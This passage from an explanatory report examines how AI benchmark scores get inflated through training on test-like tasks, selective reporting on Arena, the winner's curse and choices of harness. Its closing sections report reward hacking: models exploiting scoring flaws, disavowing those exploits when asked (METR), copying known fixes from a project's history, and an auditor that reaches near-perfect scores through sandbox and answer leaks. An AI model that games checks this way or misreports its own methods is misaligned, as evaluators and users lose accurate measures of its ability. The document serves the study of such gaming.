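A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computation used to pre-train it. When C is below a threshold c, the model only guesses and scores r. Above c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

Next, the researchers trained all the models on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 examples from the training portions of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead almost disappeared:

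| Estimated difference in accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the shared training | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after the shared training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' gain when only they received the training | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The half-point leads were not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers gave the training only to older models and reproduced a gap about as large as the original. They also measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of computation. After the shared training, that improvement was about a sixth of its original size.

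Leaked questions could have produced the same lead, so the researchers tested that explanation with two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The standard software for these tests uses the model's probabilities to calculate which answer is the most likely continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank to less than a point. Newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

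The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach a model some mathematics. If older models catch up after the same training, that training probably explains the newer models' lead, but the lead could still reflect a real improvement in mathematics. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it doesn't rule out that models improved as developers used more computation for training. Some newer models also had a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pre-training computation, and it is much smaller and costs less to run.

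These results come from old models, built before developers used reinforcement learning on today's scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on five more benchmarks and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but their figures don't show how much of a 2026 model's lead comes from practice. Later researchers have given models equal training before testing them, to compare rankings across benchmarks. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied models that had seen test questions during pre-training. They found that later training on example answers produced simple memorisation, while reinforcement learning turned the leaked material into broader ability. If the same is true of practice tasks, newer models that practise through reinforcement learning may learn more from them than the models in the 2025 study did.

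### The dispute over GLM-5.2

Observers disagreed in the summer of 2026 about how far to trust the scores of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI). One of its best results was on PostTrainBench. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported that the model ranked second at its launch in June, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranked it first among all models.

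One reason for suspicion is that Z.ai says it focused the model's training on large programming projects, difficult debugging and "automated research". PostTrainBench tests automated research, so Z.ai may have trained the model on similar tasks. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the model's benchmark results in general as a ceiling on its quality, and described its generalisation as inferior. The model's results on long programming jobs were also uneven. On SWE-Marathon, which includes tasks such as building a compiler, it scored only half as high as Opus 4.8.

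Mowshowitz also quoted an admirer of GLM-5.2, the pseudonymous Teortaxes, who considered it about equal to Opus 4.7 in almost all work with text. Teortaxes had seen it pursue a goal for hours and said no earlier Chinese agent had felt as solid. There is some support for this in its score on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that last from hours to dozens of hours, where it came within a point of Opus 4.8. A model that is good at long technical jobs in general should do well on PostTrainBench without special preparation.

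Neither commentator was discussing PostTrainBench specifically, and Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't establish whether GLM-5.2 was trained toward it. Such training is feasible. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on records of agents attempting them.

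A focus on automated research is weak evidence of gaming. If GLM-5.2 can reliably improve a small model on whatever benchmark a user chooses, that skill is useful regardless of how GLM-5.2 acquired it. Its high rank on PostTrainBench would be misleading if the skill didn't extend to other research and customers took the rank as evidence of general research ability. Testers could check this by giving GLM-5.2 and its rivals other kinds of research tasks, such as working out why a training run failed or deciding which of two ideas deserves an experiment. If GLM-5.2 ranked much lower on these tasks, specialised practice would probably explain its PostTrainBench rank.

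### When practice is gaming and when it is teaching

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies more than 2,000 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The comparison supports the researchers' proposal to let every model practise. It also shows that preparing for one event can be valuable elsewhere, and practice for a benchmark would likewise count as teaching if it made a model better at other tasks.

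Whether training toward a benchmark counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose a company wants a small model to send commands to its booking system, and BFCL uses the same kind of commands. Then the agent that raised Qwen3-4B's score to 93.5% has probably made a better product. But someone who took that score as a sign of general reasoning ability could overestimate the model, because ten hours of training on commands may not have improved its reasoning.

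Even within one ability, a model can learn different things from the same practice problems. A model trained on thousands of bug reports from a process like SWE-rebench's may learn to trace a fault through unfamiliar code, a skill programmers use every day. Or it may learn that the fault is usually in the function the report mentions, and that a short edit there tends to pass the tests. This habit also raises the score, but it fails when the fault is elsewhere.

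A private test set drawn from the same kind of task can't show whether a model has the skill or just the habit. If the benchmark's makers collect 500 new bug reports by the same process and keep them secret, a model that has memorised old answers will do badly, but one with the habit will do well because the new reports have the same regularities as the practice tasks. To expose the habit, testers have to break those regularities, for example by using reports that mention a function that didn't cause the bug, or complaints about software that is working correctly. They could also ask engineers to judge whether a repair is well designed, since a poor one can pass every test.

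People in the industry doubt that skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer far beyond the training tasks. One founder of a company that builds reinforcement learning environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Rane said there was proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells this kind of training, so Rane had little reason to play down its benefits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever have both linked models' weak generalisation to labs' heavy use of such training.

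Varied practice tasks should help a model learn general methods. A shortcut that works in one environment often fails in another, so training in hundreds of environments favors methods that work in all of them. A thousand tasks built to resemble one benchmark are therefore more likely to teach shortcuts than a thousand tasks from many kinds of work. A developer can check whether a model has learned general methods by leaving one kind of work out of training. For example, it could train a model on spreadsheets, email and expense reports, and then test it on scheduling software that the model has never used.

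## How does choosing what to submit and report raise a score?

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result will usually report a score that is too high, even if no version trained on anything like the test. This happens because the version with the highest score has probably had good luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true leaderboard rating of 1,300. Each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of 1,300. The highest of the ten measured ratings will be about 1,315 on average. The developer announces 1,315, but that variant would probably score about 1,300 if tested again.

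The average excess is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Factor | Average excess with a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A larger test reduces the excess. Four times as many questions or votes halve the standard error, and so halve the excess too.

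Real variants have different true ratings, so the one that scores highest is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise, the best measured rating will be about 22 points above average. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of that lead is real, so the developer ends up with a model that is 11 points better than its average variant and a rating that is 11 points too high. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner leads by about 34 points, of which only 7 are luck. Testing many variants can therefore be a good way to find a better model, but only in the sense of one that is better at whatever the leaderboard rewards. If voters like cheerful answers, the developer will tend to pick its most cheerful variant.

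### Private tests on Arena

The most thoroughly documented case of this kind of selection involves LM Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now goes by the name Arena. Ranking models by the percentage of votes they win would favor those that happened to face weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

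P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to ratings. A model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, which fails when a developer keeps only the highest of several results.

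*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's open models to voters less often than proprietary ones.

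Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 anonymous variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Developers could see how each variant did without having to publish the result or release the variant. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately.

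Arena denied any favoritism in its published reply. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. Private testing was routine, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. But even though the policy applies to everyone, it still favors developers that have many variants.

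### How much private testing adds

In a small experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, but a developer that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from it. Each interval extended about 21 points either side of the rating. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and the higher rating would be about 6 points too high on average. A 17-point difference is therefore unsurprising, though a single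 pair can't measure the average effect.

The larger dispute was over a simulation in the study. The study gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the researchers had drawn the ratings from a bell curve whose arbitrary width determined the result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. In Arena's own simulation, which used identical variants, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

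Arena's argument is stronger, because the figure of 100 points is weak evidence of how much luck raises a score. But Arena's own figure, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants, depends on the number of votes. It implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's later policies, the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points.

Arena also pointed out that voting continues after a model's release, so the excess shrinks. If a variant's rating is 15 points too high after 3,000 votes and the variant then receives 9,000 new ones, its rating based on all 12,000 votes will be about 4 points too high. But by then the developer may have already used the higher rating to launch the model.

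### Training on voters' questions

Developers that host their own models can also train on the prompts Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that the study undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The study's two figures add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement was mostly about which models count as open.

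This data is useful because people ask similar things from month to month. In the sample the researchers analysed, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with a language model choosing between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B:

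| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In the study, training a model on Arena prompts more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely (98.6%) with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts would gain as much with human voters.

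Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. MMLU is a poor check of this, because practice at answering users' requests is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of medicine or law. A separate set of open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test of whether the model had become more helpful or had only learned Arena users' tastes.

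The operators' choices also affect the rankings. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the mix of prompts changed. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left early would have a rating based mostly on prompts in other languages. In the study's simulation of four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

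### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating was better than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the model people could download was different from the one that earned the rating. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version".

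Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder (2025) reported the ranking and cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal. A fall of 30 places can therefore exaggerate the difference between two models.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel described the entry as optimized for chat and said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The report noted that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid submitting such a variant. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on benchmark questions. Arena said in a statement that Willison quoted that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people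 could judge the answers.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. He was founding his own company and had fallen out with Meta over its direction, so he had little reason to protect it, but his account fits what was already public about Arena. It also implies that Meta switched models on other benchmarks, though the published quotations don't identify them.

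Luck may have contributed to the 1417 rating, since the developer had tested 27 variants, but the main problem was that the rated model was not the one people could download. More votes would have made the experimental version's rating more accurate, but it still would not have measured the downloadable model. Using a separate model for each benchmark creates a similar problem, because the resulting table shows a combination of strengths that no single model has.

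A developer with only one model can still choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten, and either developer can publish an accurate chart that shows only the benchmarks where its model leads. A developer that doesn't disclose its test settings can also run each benchmark under several settings and choose which result to report.

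### What Arena changed

Arena has made several changes since the dispute. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September 2025 it added a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the public version collects enough new votes.

Arena also addressed the substitution of one model for another, which is what went wrong with Maverick. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that September did not require developers to confirm that the model they tested was the one they would release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required written confirmation of this from any developer that wanted a ranking before public release. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard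 until Arena can retest it.

Selection itself remains possible. Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, which compare as follows with a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant and allow no withdrawals | Developers receive results privately and can withdraw a variant |
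| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| List all retired models | Public list |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |

New votes after release limit how much luck can distort a rating, as Arena argued in 2025. But readers still can't tell whether a developer submitted one variant or thirty, so they don't know how cautiously to treat a preliminary rating.

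### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Even if every developer submits one model and publishes the result, the leader's score will tend to be too high, because ranking models by score is itself a form of selection. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks.

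Their method treats the benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger supply and estimates what would happen with other samples. For SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
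4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a test of 500 tasks has less noise than one of 268.

Drawing a full 500 tasks each time is more common, but it works badly when the leading models are nearly equal. The small gaps between their observed scores are partly luck, and a full-sized draw overstates how real those gaps are. In a smaller draw, noise outweighs the gaps, so the models change places much as they would on new tasks.

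SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries in the version the researchers studied, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. Other ways of drawing the tasks gave slightly larger corrections, between 1.12 and 1.20 points. The researchers also grouped models that the benchmark couldn't reliably separate, and 13 entries belonged to the leading group. Results for four of the benchmarks show how much the correction varies:

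| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 of 63 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points, and half exceeded one point. The largest were on tests with only 50 tasks. The correction is small when one model is clearly ahead. On Tau2 Telecom, which has just 114 tasks, the clear leader's score fell by less than 0.2 points.

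Xu and colleagues checked the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark in half, picking the winner on one half and testing it on the other. The winner's score was 2.38 points lower on the second half on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. These errors are larger than those for a full benchmark because half a benchmark is a noisier test. In simulations with known true scores, the winner's score exceeded its true score by an average of 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after it.

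An excess of 0.9 points matters a great deal to anyone claiming first place. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The excess matters much less to the long-term trend, because the previous leader's score was also too high, so much of the excess cancels when records are compared.

Using more tasks reduces the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, since a private test of 50 tasks is as noisy as a public one of the same size. The correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard. If a developer tested 20 variants on the same tasks and submitted one, the other 19 would be missing from the calculation and the correction would probably be too small.

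### Choosing which datasets to train for

Many leaderboards combine results from several datasets, and a developer can choose which of them to train for. Training for all of them costs more and is easier to detect, so a developer that wanted to cheat would look for the smallest set that puts its model first. Gordienko and colleagues compare the leaderboard to an election in which the datasets are voters. In an election, this is a known problem called shift bribery, in which a briber pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings without reordering the others.

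The number of datasets that the median model would need to reach first place depends on the ranking rule, and the difference is even larger on MMLU than on BIG-Bench Hard:

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers also tried ranking models by their median score and by majority votes between pairs of models. Both rules required 12 tasks, or 50%.

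A leaderboard that ranks models by the share of rivals they beat is harder to rig than one that averages their scores. Suppose a leaderboard has 24 tasks, and a model averages 50% while the leader averages 60%. The model is 240 points behind in total, so if training adds 25 points on a task, it can catch up by training on ten tasks. In a crowded field, the same ten-point difference might mean that the leader beats 95% of its rivals on a typical task and the other model beats 60%. By that measure, the model is 24 × 35 = 840 points behind in total. Coming first on a task adds at most 40 points, however large its lead, so it has to come first on 21 tasks to catch up.

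The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard when the leaderboard scores models by how many rivals they beat, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This gives little protection in practice because leaderboards usually have only a few dozen datasets, and the researchers note that developers could use existing algorithms to find good approximate answers quickly.

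The figures also depend on the strong assumptions that training on a dataset puts the model first on it, that scores on other datasets don't change, and that no rival responds. If training on one mathematics dataset also raised scores on another, the developer would need to train on fewer datasets. Scoring a model by the number of rivals it beats also has a drawback, because the model gets the same credit for winning by a tenth of a point as for winning by thirty points.

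## How do the test setup and flaws in scoring raise a score?

After choosing a model and benchmarks, a developer still has to decide how to run the tests. It picks the prompt wording, the tools the model can use, how much text the model can generate while it reasons, how many attempts the model gets and whether the model can access the internet. It also picks the harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools and memory during a test. When outsiders test an open model, they also choose which company's servers run it. Any of these choices can change the same model's score.

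A model can also raise its own score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. No developer chooses this for a particular run, but the model has usually learned the behavior in training.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a benchmark. If it gets four independent attempts and one success is enough, it fails a task only when all four attempts fail. Its pass rate is

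1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ = 0.94.

Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones, so extra attempts help less than this. If the model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it still averages 50% on one attempt, but four attempts raise its pass rate to only 67%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra's lead is therefore 32.1 points with one attempt each and 30.5 with four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3 points.

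When a model gets four attempts at a benchmark task, the scoring program identifies any that worked. A programmer given four proposed repairs has to work out which one is correct, so a four-attempt score is a poor guide to how often the model can do a job unsupervised. By contrast, averaging the results of four runs makes the score more precise without raising it.

### Prompts, harnesses and providers

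Four widely used testing programs word the prompt for GPQA Diamond differently, and their default settings for the randomness of the model's output also vary. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so one run has a standard error of about three points. Most of the six-point range may therefore be chance.

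The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. It determines how the model reads and edits files and what the model retains from earlier steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both differences are larger than the six-point rise in the best reported score during the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

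The widest differences came from the companies that host open models. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do for published scores. The lowest scores therefore mostly reflect bad service. They understate the model's ability, which can help a rival that quotes them.

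Even the format of a tester's requests can change a score. MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer service, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one.

### Four coding scores from September 2026

Four companies announced models in the first days of September 2026 and published these scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark made by the company Datacurve:

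| Model | Developer | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

The scores in the table, which put Meta's coding model first and Anthropic's far behind, come from more than one experiment, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. The companies disclosed only part of their setups and took their rivals' scores from other sources. Meta ran its own model and took the competing scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, which, according to Epoch AI, runs every model in the same simple harness at a stated level of reasoning effort. Meta's 75.4% was not on that leaderboard two days after the launch, as Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) noted. OpenAI reported the highest score each model achieved at any level of effort.

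Chance could explain the order of the top three. Their scores span 1.7 points, and DeepSWE has only 113 tasks. The margins of error that Datacurve published for earlier leading models, reproduced in entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, were four or five points either side. Fable 5.1's deficit is too large to attribute to chance so easily, but it didn't extend to other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, OpenAI's comparison table lists Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2.

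The effect of the setup is easier to see when several companies report a score for the same model. AutomationBench tests office workflows and OSWorld 2.0 tests general use of a computer:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
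| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |

Meta's AutomationBench figures for its rivals' two models are roughly double the others, so Meta was evidently not trying to make those models look weak. It must have run a different version of the test or used different settings. Comparing figures from different columns can therefore mislead. OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, more than double the score it reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who compared Astra's score with Meta's 46.7% for Sol would conclude instead that OpenAI's new model was worse than its old one.

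OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the disagreement over OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that work without the internet and uses the official settings, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading.

A company can tune the setup for its new model and then compare the result with an older or less carefully prepared run of a rival's model. Marie objects to this, but not to quoting published scores in itself. Meta acknowledged the risk of an unfair comparison in its notes on an earlier Muse Spark model. It had tested other companies' models in the same framework as its own, but warned that the tools and prompts might not suit them.

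### When a better harness is a better product

Developers can reasonably answer that customers use the harness too. People who buy a coding assistant get a model and its software together, and they care about how well the combination works. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding assistant, Muse Code, according to an announcement that Willison quotes. OpenAI updated the harness of its assistant, Codex, when it released GPT-6 Astra, and said the new combination completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous one.

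A standard harness can also understate a model's ability. DeepSWE's harness makes models edit files through the command line, although their developers may have trained them with special editing tools. ProPakistani (2026) reported that Datacurve acknowledged this limitation.

The defence holds for customers who use the same harness with the same settings. It is weaker for companies that connect the model to their own software or choose a lower effort setting to save money. It also doesn't show that the model itself has improved, since a new harness might have raised the old model's score just as much. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what AI can do at its best.

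Developers can game a benchmark by tuning a harness to it. For its FrontierCode results, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code, which it said it had not optimized for the test. The instructions were similar to those in Codex, so the setup was close to what customers get. OpenAI also used its own harness for Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. A good way to check for such tuning is to see whether the harness helps about as much on tasks that its makers didn't use to develop it.

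### How reward hacking works

In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker decides which attempts count as successes, and training makes whatever the model did in those attempts more likely. For example, the checker for a simulated help desk might count a complaint as resolved once the model closes the ticket. A model that closes tickets without helping anyone would then earn the same reward as one that solves the customers' problems, with less work. Training would strengthen this shortcut, and the model may then look for similar ones in a benchmark.

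The developer may not want this, but it designs the training and is responsible for fixing faulty checkers. The model's behavior is also more than a misunderstanding of the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described models that exploited scoring faults in its tests but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

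What the model understood hardly matters when interpreting a score. The US standards agency NIST treats any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as a threat to the measurement, whether or not it breaks a written rule. NIST adds that such loopholes put models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage.

### Full marks without doing the tasks

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a program designed to exploit benchmarks had scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without completing any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

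In a follow-up paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied an automated auditor to ten benchmarks. The auditor found 219 flaws and obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. Common flaws included poor separation between the model's workspace and the scoring program, and reference answers that the model could access.

These scores show how high a model could score by exploiting flaws in the tests. They don't show that models on public leaderboards got their scores this way, because the auditor's purpose was to find exploits. Still, the researchers restricted it to information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test, and at least one model had already exploited such a flaw. IQuest-Coder-V1 was advertised as scoring 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software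 it was supposed to repair. If it could have solved none of those tasks unaided, its score would have been about 61%.

Many of the flaws can be repaired. Wang and colleagues used the auditor in a loop that alternately attacked and patched four of the better-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks had none left within three rounds. But a different attacker might find other flaws.

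### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, also uses bugs that programmers have already fixed. A model that was not trained on a fix may still find it during the test, on the web or in the project's saved history.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor measured this by running the benchmark again with the project history removed and nearly all internet access blocked. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort, fell 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor changed both conditions at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of internet access.

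Cursor also had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Those successes account for about 55 points of the original score, but the restrictions lowered it by only 14. If the auditor was right, Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those tasks without looking anything up.

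Results on a sister benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show what this does to comparisons between models:

| Model and effort level | Normal access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
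| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 scored almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with normal access but only six points higher with restricted access, so well over half of the apparent progress disappeared. Raising Opus 4.8 from low to maximum effort added nearly 12 points with normal access and fewer than 8 with restricted access, which suggests that the model spent some of its extra effort finding answers. Composer 2.5 also dropped from just above GPT-5.5 to just below it with restricted access.

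The restrictions also blocked documentation that an honest programmer would read, which may explain part of the fall. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Anthropic and prefers tests built on private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest fall in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish that. Researchers at three Chinese institutions found a similar fall when they closed the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, with one of the highest-ranked models losing 21.48 points, according to Vaughan (2026) in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*.

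People use a SWE-bench score to predict how well a model will handle their own bugs, for which nobody has published fixes. Looking up an existing fix is still sensible for a programmer, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it.

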